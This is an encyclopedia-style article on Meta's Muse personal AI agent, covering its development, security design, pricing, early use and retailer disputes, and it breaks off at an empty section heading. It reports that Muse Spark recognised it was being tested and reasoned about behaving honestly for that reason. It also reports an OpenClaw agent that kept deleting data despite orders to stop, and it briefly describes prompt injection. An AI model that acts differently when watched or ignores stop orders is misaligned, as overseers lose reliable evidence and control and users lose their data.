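# Meta's Muse AI agent and its expansion at Connect 2026

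## Personal AI agents and Meta's path to Muse, up to August 2026

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta launched it in the United States on September 8, 2026, and fifteen days later, at its yearly Connect conference, put it at the center of its software and device plans. The launch drew attention because large technology companies had rarely offered an agent to the general public, as the New York Times noted in an article that the Oman Observer published as *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026).

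### Agents and chatbots

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as booking or buying, instead of only answering questions. The term has no settled definition yet, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers.

*Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) used email to explain how an agent differs from a chatbot. If a coworker emails to ask whether a meeting can move to Thursday, a chatbot user copies the message into the chat, asks for a reply, reads the draft, pastes it into the mail program and sends it. An agent that already has access to the user's mailbox reads the message when it arrives, works out an answer and sends it.

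An agent combines an ordinary program that can execute a job, such as opening an application, with a large language model, the kind of AI that writes a chatbot's answers. The model works out the steps, so nobody has to specify them in advance. Mistakes are also more serious, because an agent may already have sent a bad email to a coworker, whereas a bad draft only wastes a minute of the reader's time.

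### OpenClaw

Many enthusiasts first saw what personal AI agents could do through OpenClaw, a free, open-source program by the developer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can handle email, calendars and other services, operating the computer much as a person would.

Developers took to OpenClaw, but few other people did. *Meta plans to launch its OpenClaw rival within weeks* (The Next Web, 2026) attributes this to the setup, in which users have to type commands into a terminal, choose an AI model and decide which passwords and permissions to hand over. The program is free, but the computing it uses is not, and Steinberger ran up a monthly bill of $1.3 million by running agents at scale. Simpler packaging would fix the setup but not another obstacle. Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called 'Hatch'*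 cites a New York Magazine writer's complaint that nontechnical people may struggle to find problems in their lives that software can solve.

OpenClaw also posed risks. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's own AI lab, posted screenshots of an OpenClaw agent that kept deleting data while she typed orders to stop. Accounts of the damage differ. Gizmodo wrote that she lost her entire inbox, while Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* mentioned files on her Mac. Meta remained interested in agents despite the episode. Gizmodo reported that the company tried to buy OpenClaw early in 2026, and Steinberger described Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as briefly obsessed with it.

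### Personal superintelligence and the Muse models

By then Meta had been describing a product of this kind for half a year as "personal superintelligence." Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses human ability. In a memo that Fortune (2025) published on July 2, 2025, Zuckerberg announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. The division's aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone."

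Zuckerberg described the idea in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, on July 30. He argued that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally toward automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on a dole. Meta would instead give each person an AI that knew them well and worked toward their own goals. He expected glasses and similar devices to become people's main computers because they can see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. The letter gives no test for when an assistant becomes a superintelligence, and Meta has used the phrase freely since. It presented a model in April 2026 as the first step toward personal superintelligence, and in September *Introducing Muse* (2026) called the agent a first step too.

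The new lab released the model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. It takes in text, images and video and can use software tools. Its predecessor, Llama 4, had met a lukewarm reception, according to eMarketer's *Meta debuts Muse Spark to power AI across its apps*. Meta claimed in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that its new methods could match a Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the computing power. Meta kept Muse Spark's design and code private. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described this as a pivot from the company's open-source strategy.

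Meta acknowledged that in April Muse Spark was still weak at coding and at long, multi-step tasks, which are the main purpose of a personal agent. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested a near-final version, found that Muse Spark recognized it was in a test more often than any other model the group had seen. In some cases, it reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. This makes good behavior in tests weaker evidence of how the model behaves in use. Meta found early signs that this awareness affected the model's behavior on a small subset of its alignment tests, but decided that this was no reason to hold back the release.

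Meta went on to give the Muse name to several easily confused products. Muse on its own is the agent, the whole working system with its own browser, memory and stored logins. Muse Spark is the AI model that powered the agent at launch. Meta can replace the model and keep the agent, and during development it planned to do so.

| Name | What it is | Release in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | AI model | April 8 |
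| Muse Spark 1.2 | Update to the model | August 5 |
| Muse Code | Agent for programmers, which runs in a terminal | August 5 |
| Muse Glimmer | Smaller model that others can download and run | August 10 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Update to the model | September 2 |
| Muse | Personal agent | September 8 |

The September update to Muse Spark was the most relevant to the agent. Meta said it significantly improved coding and agentic tasks, areas close to those where it had named gaps in April. Wang told Axios that the improvements would help with personal agents (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). But when the agent launched, the New York Times judged that Muse Spark trailed the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

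### Hatch

In late April 2026, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was building a personal agent. In May, The Information reported that the agent was codenamed Hatch and that Meta planned to have it, a consumer version of OpenClaw, ready for internal testing by the end of June. To train it, Meta had built closed copies of real websites, including DoorDash, Etsy, Reddit, Yelp and Outlook, where the agent could practice without placing real orders or sending real mail. According to The Next Web, which drew on The Information's reporting, Hatch used Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, models from Meta's rival Anthropic, during development, and Meta planned to move it to Muse Spark before launch.

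In July, Meta opened Hatch to employees outside the superintelligence lab, according to an internal memo that Business Insider obtained and Shopifreaks summarized in *Meta is testing Hatch with employees* (2026). Meta told staff in the memo that the agent had its own computer, kept working after the app closed and asked before doing anything sensitive.

Employees disagreed about how far to trust Hatch. Some told WIRED that they used it to book personal appointments and found it effective. Others hesitated to connect their private email and calendars because they worried about privacy and about the agent botching something important. Meta had earlier recorded employees' keystrokes to collect AI training data, a project it later paused, and WIRED's sources said this had reduced trust in the company's AI tools. These accounts come from a few unnamed people, but they are informative because Meta's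 staff knew the company's practices better than its customers would.

Meta was also considering a premium plan at up to $199.99 a month, according to documents that The Information reviewed. Another report described the plan as having five to ten times the free version's daily capacity. Jeremiah Dillon, a product marketer at the software company Confluent, wrote on X that the market for a consumer OpenClaw at that price was exactly zero. Meta settled on a free version and paid plans at $20 and $100.

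### What Manus and Dreamer contributed

Meta also brought in outside expertise. In December 2025 it bought Manus, a Singapore-based startup with Chinese roots, for a reported price of more than $2 billion, according to Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025). Manus already had a general-purpose agent that worked inside a virtual computer. In its best-known demonstration, the agent opened a ZIP file of job applications, scored them and ranked the best candidates. Muse also works on its own computer in the cloud, which might suggest that it came from Manus.

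Nobody has shown that Muse contains any code from Manus. In April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission ordered Meta and Manus to undo their deal, saying it broke rules on foreign investment and technology exports. The Next Web (2026) reported that from the start of June, Meta's employees could no longer use Manus tools for internal projects and had to move existing work onto Meta's own systems. Manus announced in August that it would become independent again. By then Meta had built some Manus technology into products including Instagram, according to South China Morning Post reporting cited in eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* (2026). The Next Web noted in *China would not let Meta keep Manus* that neither company has explained what stayed with Meta. Meta's engineers probably learned something from working alongside Manus for about eight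 months.

In March 2026, Meta hired the founders and team of Dreamer, a startup that helped people create their own agents, to work on agents. It also took a non-exclusive license to Dreamer's technology but did not buy the company, according to The Star's *Meta hires Dreamer's founders in latest bet* (2026). One founder, David Singleton, became a vice president of engineering at Meta Superintelligence Labs and explained Muse's security design to WIRED at the launch. So Dreamer's people contributed to Muse, though Meta has not said how much of Dreamer's software went into it.

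### The August essay

On August 10, 2026, Meta published a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg, *The Future is for Everyone*. Thirteen days earlier, the Wall Street Journal had published his opinion piece *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026).

Zuckerberg wrote that everyone would have an agent that understood their goals and worked around the clock on their health, career, finances, relationships and home. His own agent already monitored his sleep, watched him train and ordered the ingredients for weekend baking with his daughter. People would reach their agents through any device, including glasses. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power through an auction, which he said would guarantee the lowest possible price. He also promised a fully private mode, in which even Meta could not see a person's information or give anyone else access to it. Muse launched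 without that mode, which Meta said would follow later in the year.

The essay also addressed safety. AI developers commonly use "alignment" to mean making an AI's behavior match human intentions and values. Zuckerberg objected that people's values conflict, so no single AI could be benevolent to everyone. He wanted each agent to share its owner's goals, within legal and safety limits, so that many agents with different owners would keep one another in check. As an example, he argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

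That works only if the lawyers are about equally good, and the auction would make the agents unequal, since people who paid more would have more computing power behind theirs. An even weaker step is Zuckerberg's reasoning that if billions of people come to use and scrutinize personal agents, Meta and others will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. Wide use would show that people trust their agents, but not that the trust is deserved, because people can rely for years on a product that serves them badly.

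Several critics instead attacked Meta's motives and record. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* described the future in the essay as "primarily good for Meta." PPC Land, which covers the advertising trade, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising," the source of about 98% of Meta's revenue in the second quarter. The omission matters especially for a personal agent, because software that helps its owner choose what to buy could be made to favor advertisers. When Muse launched, Meta said it would not share people's conversations with its ad systems. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* identified Meta's history with privacy and attention as the problem.

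The essay also came at an awkward time, days after a Meta model had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Roy Austin, formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, responded more gently. In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, Austin (2026) conceded that the essay reads, at first glance, as a refreshing change from the pessimism of other AI executives.

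### Connect before 2026

Connect is Meta's yearly conference for products and developers, and in the two years before Muse its main news was hardware and virtual worlds. In 2024 Meta showed Orion, a prototype controlled with a wristband, and demonstrated Hyperscape, which displays lifelike copies of real places in a headset. In September 2025 it announced three lines of AI glasses: the second generation of its Ray-Ban Meta glasses at $379, the sports-oriented Oakley Meta Vanguard at $499, and the Meta Ray-Ban Display at $799, its first AI glasses with a screen in the lens (Meta, 2025). Much of the rest of the 2025 conference covered tools and entertainment for the metaverse, Meta's name for shared three-dimensional worlds.

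In 2025, Meta was already promoting glasses as the ideal form for personal superintelligence because an assistant in them would have access to what the wearer saw and heard. At the time, though, its assistant mostly answered questions and described surroundings. For 2026, Meta invited people to its campus in Menlo Park, California, on September 23 and 24. In the invitation, *Save the Date*, it promised news of VR, wearables, the metaverse and AI, and mentioned Muse Spark but no agent.

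## The September 8 launch: what Muse does and how it carries out a task

Muse looks like a text-message thread. The user types what needs doing, and Muse answers, asks questions and reports back in the same conversation. At launch, it was available in the Muse app for iPhone and Android, at muse.ai and in WhatsApp. Meta limited it to adults in the United States, Ortutay reported, and said support for its AI glasses would come soon. Muse later became available in four countries, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (2026), while people in India were still on a waiting list.

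New users can name their agent, pick an avatar and set how proactive it should be. Meta promised no learning curve, in contrast to OpenClaw, which uses terminal commands. Bell (2026) largely agreed after testing Muse for a few days, reporting "very little" learning curve in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*.

The jobs range from a single email to projects that last months. Meta's examples include booking travel, filling out forms, lowering a bill and selling a car for a better price. Ortutay mentioned a yearlong exercise plan and setting up a new business. Muse can also make documents, web pages and small interactive tools that Meta calls Artifacts, such as a spending tracker or a study guide, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026). Meta did not report in its launch announcement how often Muse completes these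 jobs correctly.

### Prices and limits

Muse is free up to 100 million tokens a week, Zuckerberg said on Threads, Meta's social network for short messages. A token is a piece of text about four characters long, so the allowance is roughly 400 million characters. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Muse Let Me Waste a Mind-Boggling Amount of Free Compute* called it a lot. It would be practically endless for a chatbot, but an agent uses tokens much faster. The web pages and emails it reads count toward the limit, as do the user's messages, and on a long job the model rereads the same material many times.

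Most people should still stay well within the limit. In a rough forecast of Meta's costs, *Meta just launched its most important product since WhatsApp and Instagram* (UncoverAlpha, 2026) assumed that an average user would need 5 to 10 million tokens a week, enough for a handful of jobs.

UncoverAlpha, an investor newsletter, also estimated what a software developer would pay Meta for the full weekly allowance of 100 million tokens. Muse Spark 1.3, the model behind Muse at launch, had a list price of $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written. If the model reads nine tokens for every one it writes, the allowance would cost about $155 a week, or roughly $8,000 a year. That estimate is probably too high for an agent's work, because Meta charges only $0.15 per million tokens for stored text that the model reads again. If all the reading were charged at that rate, the weekly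 cost would be $56. Developers who let Meta train on their data would pay about $11.

Heavier users can buy one of two monthly plans, Power at $20 or Maximum at $100. Wang told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users and that subscriptions help cover the computing costs of "real power users." The paid plans therefore seem to offer more capacity rather than extra abilities, though Meta gave no token allowance for either in its announcement.

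Muse carries no advertising. At launch, Wang said only that Meta was exploring commerce as another source of revenue. *Muse's mission* (Reece, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg said at Connect that Meta expected to profit over time from a small fee on transactions. In an earlier interview cited by UncoverAlpha, he had suggested that the business on the other side of the sale might pay the fee.

### The Muse Secure VM and Sentinel

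Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on Meta's servers. Meta calls this the Muse Secure VM. In *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, Albergotti (2026) compared Muse to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information on command.

The machine runs Linux and has a browser, a file system and a terminal. It can run programs that Muse writes for itself, scheduled jobs and several helper agents at once. Its files and logins persist between conversations. Meta advertised the machine's protections as the first of their kind, but other companies also offered users their own server. Reece pointed out that OpenAI's ChatGPT Work came with one of the same size, 8 GB, though hardly anyone knew about it.

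Unlike OpenClaw, Muse runs separately from the user's own computer and files, so a bad command should damage only the virtual machine or services the user has connected. Those services may include the user's entire mailbox, which would limit how much the separation helps.

The separation is also mainly from other users. Meta's AI model runs outside the virtual machine, so some data has to leave it. Sheasha (2026) wrote in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Muse sends out limited data to run the model and for telemetry (technical reports on how the software is working). Meta may also use people's interactions to train its models unless they opt out.

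Company policy forbids Meta's staff to look inside a user's virtual machine, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) noted that they technically could. The promise to keep conversations away from Meta's ad systems is likewise "a policy rather than a property of the system," as Constantin wrote in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026). Meta intends the promised Muse Confidential VM to close that gap with a key that only the user holds.

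A separate program, Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine and controls what Muse can do outside that machine. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user for permission. If the user has already given a permission that covers the action, Sentinel can allow it without asking again. Muse cannot override the decision, and Meta said that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval.

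### Booking a weekend trip

Suppose a user in Chicago wants to spend an October weekend in Nashville with a friend for less than $900. This invented example shows how the functions Meta described at launch work together.

The user sends Muse a message with the city, the month and the budget. Muse can use that message, what it remembers from earlier conversations and, if the user has connected them, services such as mail and a calendar. It then plans to find a free weekend, compare flights and hotels, book them and write to the friend. The Muse Spark model works out these steps. Meta trained it for such work, including using tools that were not in its training and following the original instructions throughout long jobs. The user can correct the plan by sending another message.

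#### Reading the calendar

Muse needs a connector to find a free weekend. A connector is a link that lets Muse read data or take actions in another service. At launch, connectors covered email, calendars, payments, health, smart homes, restaurants, shopping, music, events, Instagram and Facebook. UncoverAlpha noted that the Facebook and Instagram connectors included tools for running a business and buying ads.

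Sheasha said that Meta worked with each outside company to build its connector and wrote detailed instructions for Muse on how to use it well. If Meta has not built a connector for a service but the service lets other programs connect to it, Muse can write one itself. Otherwise, Muse uses the service's website through the browser, much as a person would.

Users choose separately whether Muse can read from a service and whether it can make changes there. Muse can find a free weekend with read access to the calendar and needs write access only to add the flights. A user can also let Muse read email without letting it send any.

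Even read access to a whole calendar can show Muse a user's doctor's appointments along with their free weekends. According to Axios, people can set narrower permissions within a service and limit them to one task, one transaction or a period of time. The user sets the calendar permissions when connecting it, and Sentinel applies them each time Muse tries to read it.

#### Searching and logging in

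Once it has found a free weekend, Muse opens the browser on its virtual machine and compares flights and hotels. The user can watch the browser. Muse sees the pages it opens, and Sentinel checks its outgoing requests. The user would not normally have to approve each search, because Meta designed Muse to go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorized.

Someone can hide instructions on a website to make a visiting agent do something its owner never wanted, an attack known as prompt injection. Meta trained its model to watch for such instructions. Sheasha wrote that the engineers also designed the system assuming the agent might be under attack, and tried to limit the damage it could do.

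To get a member's discount at a hotel, Muse may need to log in to the user's hotel account. It can use a stored password without seeing it, because the password stays in secure storage that Muse can't access and the system enters it on the hotel's login page. The same protection covers passwords that users type into Muse's browser. Meta said Muse would later support the password manager 1Password, so that people could use logins they had already saved there.

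Muse's access to email could have undone much of this protection, because anyone who can read a mailbox can request a password reset from another website and open the link that arrives. UncoverAlpha explained that the email connector therefore withholds password-reset links, one-time codes and passwordless login links. As long as the filter catches every such message, Muse cannot use the mailbox to take over the user's other accounts, though the user may have to step in when a site emails a code.

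Some companies do not want agents on their sites. Axios reported that Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Muse may be able to reserve a table in Nashville through Resy, but the user could then lose their account.

#### Working after the user leaves

The user can close the app while Muse is still searching, because the virtual machine runs in Meta's cloud. If flights are too expensive on Monday, Muse can check them again every morning and send a message when the price drops. Its permissions stay the same during this time, and Sentinel continues to check what it tries to do. An action that needs the user's approval has to wait for an answer, so a cheap fare could disappear while the user is asleep.

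An agent is useful because it can work unattended, but that is also when its mistakes are hardest to stop. Sheasha recalled that when Meta's staff first gave Muse access to their inboxes and calendars and let it run by itself, it "didn’t always work out as planned." He expected Muse to keep making mistakes after the launch, but fewer and less harmful ones because of the safety systems.

#### Approving and paying

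If Muse finds flights and a room for $840, it has to ask the user before it buys them. UncoverAlpha wrote that when a shop already has the user's card on file, the user receives an approval request with the exact details of the purchase. The request goes to the user without passing through the AI model, so an attacker who has fooled the model cannot use it to reword the request.

The user makes the final decision but depends on Muse's work. If Muse picks a room for October 16 instead of October 9, the request may accurately show the wrong choice, and whether the user notices depends on how carefully they read it. The title of The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* gives an idea of the sums at stake.

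At a hotel where the user has never booked, Muse can pay with Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a card number for that purchase alone. According to UncoverAlpha, the number works only for one seller and one amount, within a limited time. Neither Muse nor the hotel receives the user's real card number, and a thief who stole the temporary one could do little with it. Meta said that Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service, would soon be another option.

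Muse was also the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections. The protections include free coverage for lost or damaged items, price-drop protection, free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. These terms suit physical goods better than travel, because a buyer cannot simply return a nonrefundable hotel room. Meta did not specify in its announcement whether the protections apply to hotels and flights.

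Muse also asks before it sends an email, so the user should see the message to the friend before it goes out. It is less clear how this works for someone who has already let Muse send mail for them. Meta listed email among the sensitive actions that Muse checks with the user first, while TechRepublic wrote only that such actions "can require" approval.

#### Keeping a record

Finally, Muse keeps what Meta calls a complete audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do. The user can look up which flights it booked and which emails it sent, then disconnect the calendar if Muse no longer needs it. Checking the planned actions can help a user stop a mistake in time, but it may be too late to undo one found among the past actions, such as a nonrefundable booking.

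### Memory and unprompted suggestions

Muse remembers details from conversations, even those a user mentioned only once. If a user once wrote that a friend from a trip to Nashville was vegetarian, Muse could take this into account when looking for restaurants. In a similar example from Meta, Muse suggests a menu for a dinner party and recalls the guests' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. Muse can also turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list.

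Users can tell Muse to forget specific things it has learned. Meta did not say in the announcement whether this also removes the information from conversations it has already used for training.

Muse also uses its memory to make unprompted suggestions. The app has an ideas tab, which UncoverAlpha considered useful because most people do not yet know what to ask an agent to do. Overnight, Muse reviews what it has learned and proposes next steps, which its developers call "learning through the night."

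A Muse agent may also learn from other people's agents. UncoverAlpha reported that Zuckerberg has described Muse agents as a fleet that can gather anonymized insights from all users. An agent could then tell someone what people with similar connected services mostly use Muse for. This would make Muse more useful as more people joined, but some information would have to leave the separate virtual machines, even if Meta removed the names.

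Suggestions could also become a form of advertising. In one promotional picture, Muse offers to order Halloween costumes. A busy parent might appreciate the reminder, but if Meta takes a fee on the sale, it has a reason to make Muse suggest buying something even when last year's costume would do. Reece welcomed the transaction fee, arguing that it avoids some of the problems with ads, which reward a company for holding people's attention. But a fee rewards the company for making sales, and users cannot easily tell whether it influenced a suggestion.

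### The problem of too many approval requests

The Nashville trip needs the user's approval only a few times, for the purchases and the email to the friend. The dozens of small actions Muse takes online while comparing flights and hotels don't need approval. Meta's executives told Axios they did not want users to have to approve every small action because people might start approving requests reflexively, which would undermine the safety the requests are meant to provide.

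Anthropic has found evidence of this problem among its own users, who approved roughly 93% of permission requests. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic's more worrying finding is that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. The company responded much as Meta did, by adding a mode to Claude Code, its programming agent, that approves safer actions automatically. Muse's users may differ from Anthropic's, but there is little reason to expect people booking a trip on their phones to read requests more carefully than people supervising a programming agent.

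A trip might take 60 outside actions, one of which is a mistake. If Muse asks about all 60, it will ask about the mistake, but the user may have stopped reading the requests long before then. If Muse asks about only three, the user will probably read them properly, but if the mistake is among the other 57, only Sentinel can stop it in time.

Much therefore depends on which actions count as sensitive. Spending money is easy to classify, but a hotel form that asks for the friend's phone number is harder. Filling it in costs nothing, but it gives an outside website information about someone who never agreed to use Muse.

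Standing permissions are also a compromise, because they spare the user repeated questions but require a decision before the user knows every situation in which Muse will rely on it. Permission to send email may seem sensible when Muse is confirming a restaurant booking, but much less so a month later, when it is replying to the user's boss. Time limits reduce this risk, but Muse has to ask again when the permission expires. Even if each job produces only a few requests, they add up for someone who uses Muse for many purchases a week.

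Other protections work even when people stop reading. Anthropic wrote that it has put most of its engineering effort into limiting what an agent can do, instead of relying on a person to supervise it. Link's temporary card is one such limit. Even if a user approves the hotel booking without looking, the hotel cannot charge more than the fixed amount, and nobody can use the card anywhere else. The card does not prevent a booking for the wrong weekend at the same price.

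## How users, shops and investors responded in September 2026

### Early use

The Information reported on September 22 that more than 500,000 people had used Muse in its first week. At Connect a day later, Zuckerberg said that "millions" had tried it. Newsroom America's *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026) reports both figures. The first covers seven days, while Zuckerberg's covers just over two weeks and includes people who tried Muse only once.

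Users sent Muse about two million prompts in the first week, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026). That is roughly four per user, which would be very little for a chatbot, but one message to an agent can start a job that lasts for days.

ClawBeat's *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1* (2026) gives an estimate of 642,000 daily Muse users on American phones within 12 days of launch, about three times as many as ChatGPT's mobile app had at the same point. The comparison favors Muse, because ChatGPT had been on the web for months before its app came out, and many of its users were already happy with the website.

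By about October 1, more than three million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal data cited in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. More than four million used it in some way each week, and Meta could truthfully advertise either number as its weekly users. The additional million or so may have opened the app only to read a suggestion or check on a job.

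Hutchinson's *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (2026) reported that downloads had passed five million by then. That total counts people who download the app but never open it, and leaves out those who use Muse only through WhatsApp or the web. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that about 30% of new users in the United States were still using the app a week after installing it, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026).

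Muse also reached the top of Apple's US App Store by September 22, according to *Meta(META.US)Muse掀起“AI颠覆交易” 金融、保险、旅游股集体下挫* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. It was still first when the analyst firm Techsponential wrote up the conference in *Meta Connect 2026* (2026). The rank mainly reflects recent iPhone downloads compared with other apps, so it is a better sign of curiosity than of regular use. Meta was also promoting Muse heavily, and Sensor Tower estimated that Muse took up 23% of Meta's own advertising spending in September.

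Muse had a much smaller first week than Threads, Meta's social network, which reached 100 million users in five days. But Threads opened in about 100 countries at once, and people could join in a few taps with their Instagram accounts. Muse was open only to adults in the United States, and it is of limited use until someone connects their email or calendar. The Threads figure also counts everyone who signed up, whether or not they did anything afterward.

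### What shops could lose

When people browse a shop's website, the shop sees what they search for and what they almost buy, and it can show them advertisements and suggest a matching item at the checkout. If the visit goes well, they may go straight there next time. When Muse does the shopping, the customer sees only a few options in a chat, and the shop may see little more than an order. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes the threat to Amazon similarly, as a loss of its direct relationship with shoppers, its advertising and its control over data.

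Advertising is the easiest of these losses to quantify. Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from it, nearly 10% of its revenue, according to *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026). Much of that comes from sellers who pay to appear high in the search results, because shoppers often buy one of the first things they see. An agent told to look for quality first and price second has no reason to favor sellers who paid. Perplexity, an AI company that Amazon sued over a shopping agent, said that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's ads, RetailWire reported.

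Meta has the same problem. A stock analyst who writes as Mostly Borrowed Ideas saw a T-shirt advertised on one of Meta's apps and asked Muse whether to buy it. Muse said the brand was poor value and suggested a better one, according to 龙's *体验了Muse后，我清仓了Airbnb*. This is only one anecdote, but an agent that gives honest advice will sometimes persuade a user not to buy from one of Meta's advertisers.

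Zuckerberg plans to charge a small fee on each sale, though Meta has not said how large it would be. Morgan Stanley expects shopping through agents to reach between $190 billion and $385 billion a year in the United States by 2030. If Muse handled all of it and Meta took 1%, the fee would bring in at most about $3.9 billion a year. Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. A fee that small would not come close to replacing advertising, so Meta would have good reason to raise it later.

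The fee would add to what a retailer already spends on finding customers, unless Muse brought in people who would otherwise have bought elsewhere. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, raised the more basic question of whether shoppers want agents to buy things for them. Zuckerberg has since said that shopping is the most common use of Muse, though he did not say how much of it ends in a purchase.

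### Amazon's block and Resy's warning

Amazon blocked Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from the agent as Amazon had asked, Bishop (2026) reported late on September 20 in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Anyone who sends Muse to Amazon now gets an automatic message that the agent's access is unauthorized, according to Kitson (2026) in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*.

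Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Muse. It objected that Muse captured customers' login details and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or which company had made it, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). TechSpot thought the claim about login details partly contradicted Meta's assurance that Muse never sees a password. Both claims can be true, because Meta's servers still store a password that is hidden from the AI model, and Amazon's customers have to trust Meta with it.

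The complaint about disclosure also has a technical basis. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code, found that on many sites it fills in the checkout form through an ordinary browser, typing the card details as a person would. Another commentator quoted by PPC Land, Brent Peterson, said this looks like the spam bots that shops have fought for years. A shop cannot easily tell a paying customer's agent from a program copying its prices. If Muse identified itself, shops could tell the difference but could also block it more easily, which gives Meta a reason not to identify it.

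Amazon also had commercial motives. It was already blocking dozens of other AI bots. It was also investing in its own shopping tools, including a chatbot called Rufus and an experimental buying agent called Buy for Me, so it doesn't seem to object to AI shopping in general.

Amazon had also just suffered a setback in court. On August 4, a federal appeals court threw out a preliminary injunction against the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win under either federal or Californian computer-fraud law (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). The decision made it harder to stop agents through the courts, but it did not oblige Amazon to let them in. It may also protect Muse less than Comet, because Comet runs on the user's own device while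 Muse visits shops from Meta's servers, and a court could decide that this difference matters.

The block was still in place in late November, when Herrera reported that the two companies were negotiating an end to it. The main issues were advertising and how Muse would handle search results. The prominence of advertising in the talks suggests that security was not Amazon's only concern. That month, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company might let outside agents in for a "fair exchange of value." In October he had played down the threat, telling investors that few customers bought through such agents because the experience was still not great.

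The restaurant-booking service Resy has targeted users instead of the agent, threatening to delete their accounts. This puts the risk on diners, who may not know the rule exists. An Amazon customer whose agent is blocked can still buy the item directly, but a diner who loses a Resy account can no longer book through Resy at all. Resy does have a problem that most shops do not. A popular restaurant has few tables on a Saturday night, and thousands of agents checking for cancellations around the clock would leave little for people who look for themselves. Resy's competitor OpenTable, by contrast, is among the services that Muse can connect to.

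### The shops that joined

At Connect, three days after news of the block, Meta named Walmart, Best Buy, Gap, Sephora and Wayfair among its new retail partners. Fried (2026), in *Meta debuts "Muse Charm," bringing viral assistant to keychain*, wrote that the growing list made Amazon's refusal stand out. These retailers have a reason to join, because Muse will send them some of Amazon's customers if it cannot shop at Amazon.

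Muse can visit most shops through its browser without a partnership, but this is slow and tends to break when a page changes. With a direct connection, the shop's computers can send Muse exact prices and stock levels and take the order without a form. The shop also knows it is dealing with an agent.

Shopify, which runs the online stores of many smaller merchants, has such a connection to Muse. Kaziukėnas found that Muse can search Shopify's catalog directly and pay through its systems, although Meta's launch announcement described Shop Pay as still to come. He thought the connection most likely used the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents that Google introduced in January 2026. According to Manil Uppal, who builds commerce tools for agents, Shopify must approve an agent before it can use the protocol, and each merchant must then accept the agent. Payments can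 also go through Stripe's Link.

Companies can build their own connectors and submit them to Meta for review. Meta had published no fees for this by September 22, according to ClawBeat. Neither Meta's launch announcement nor Fried's report from Connect explains whether large retailers such as Walmart pay for each sale or have any say in how Muse presents their products.

Walmart and Wayfair had already helped Google introduce its protocol, so their decision to work with Meta probably reflects an interest in agents generally more than in Muse. Most shops had not adopted Google's protocol. In May, the software company Originality.ai checked more than three million websites and found only 26 that had published the files the protocol uses.

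### The fall in share prices

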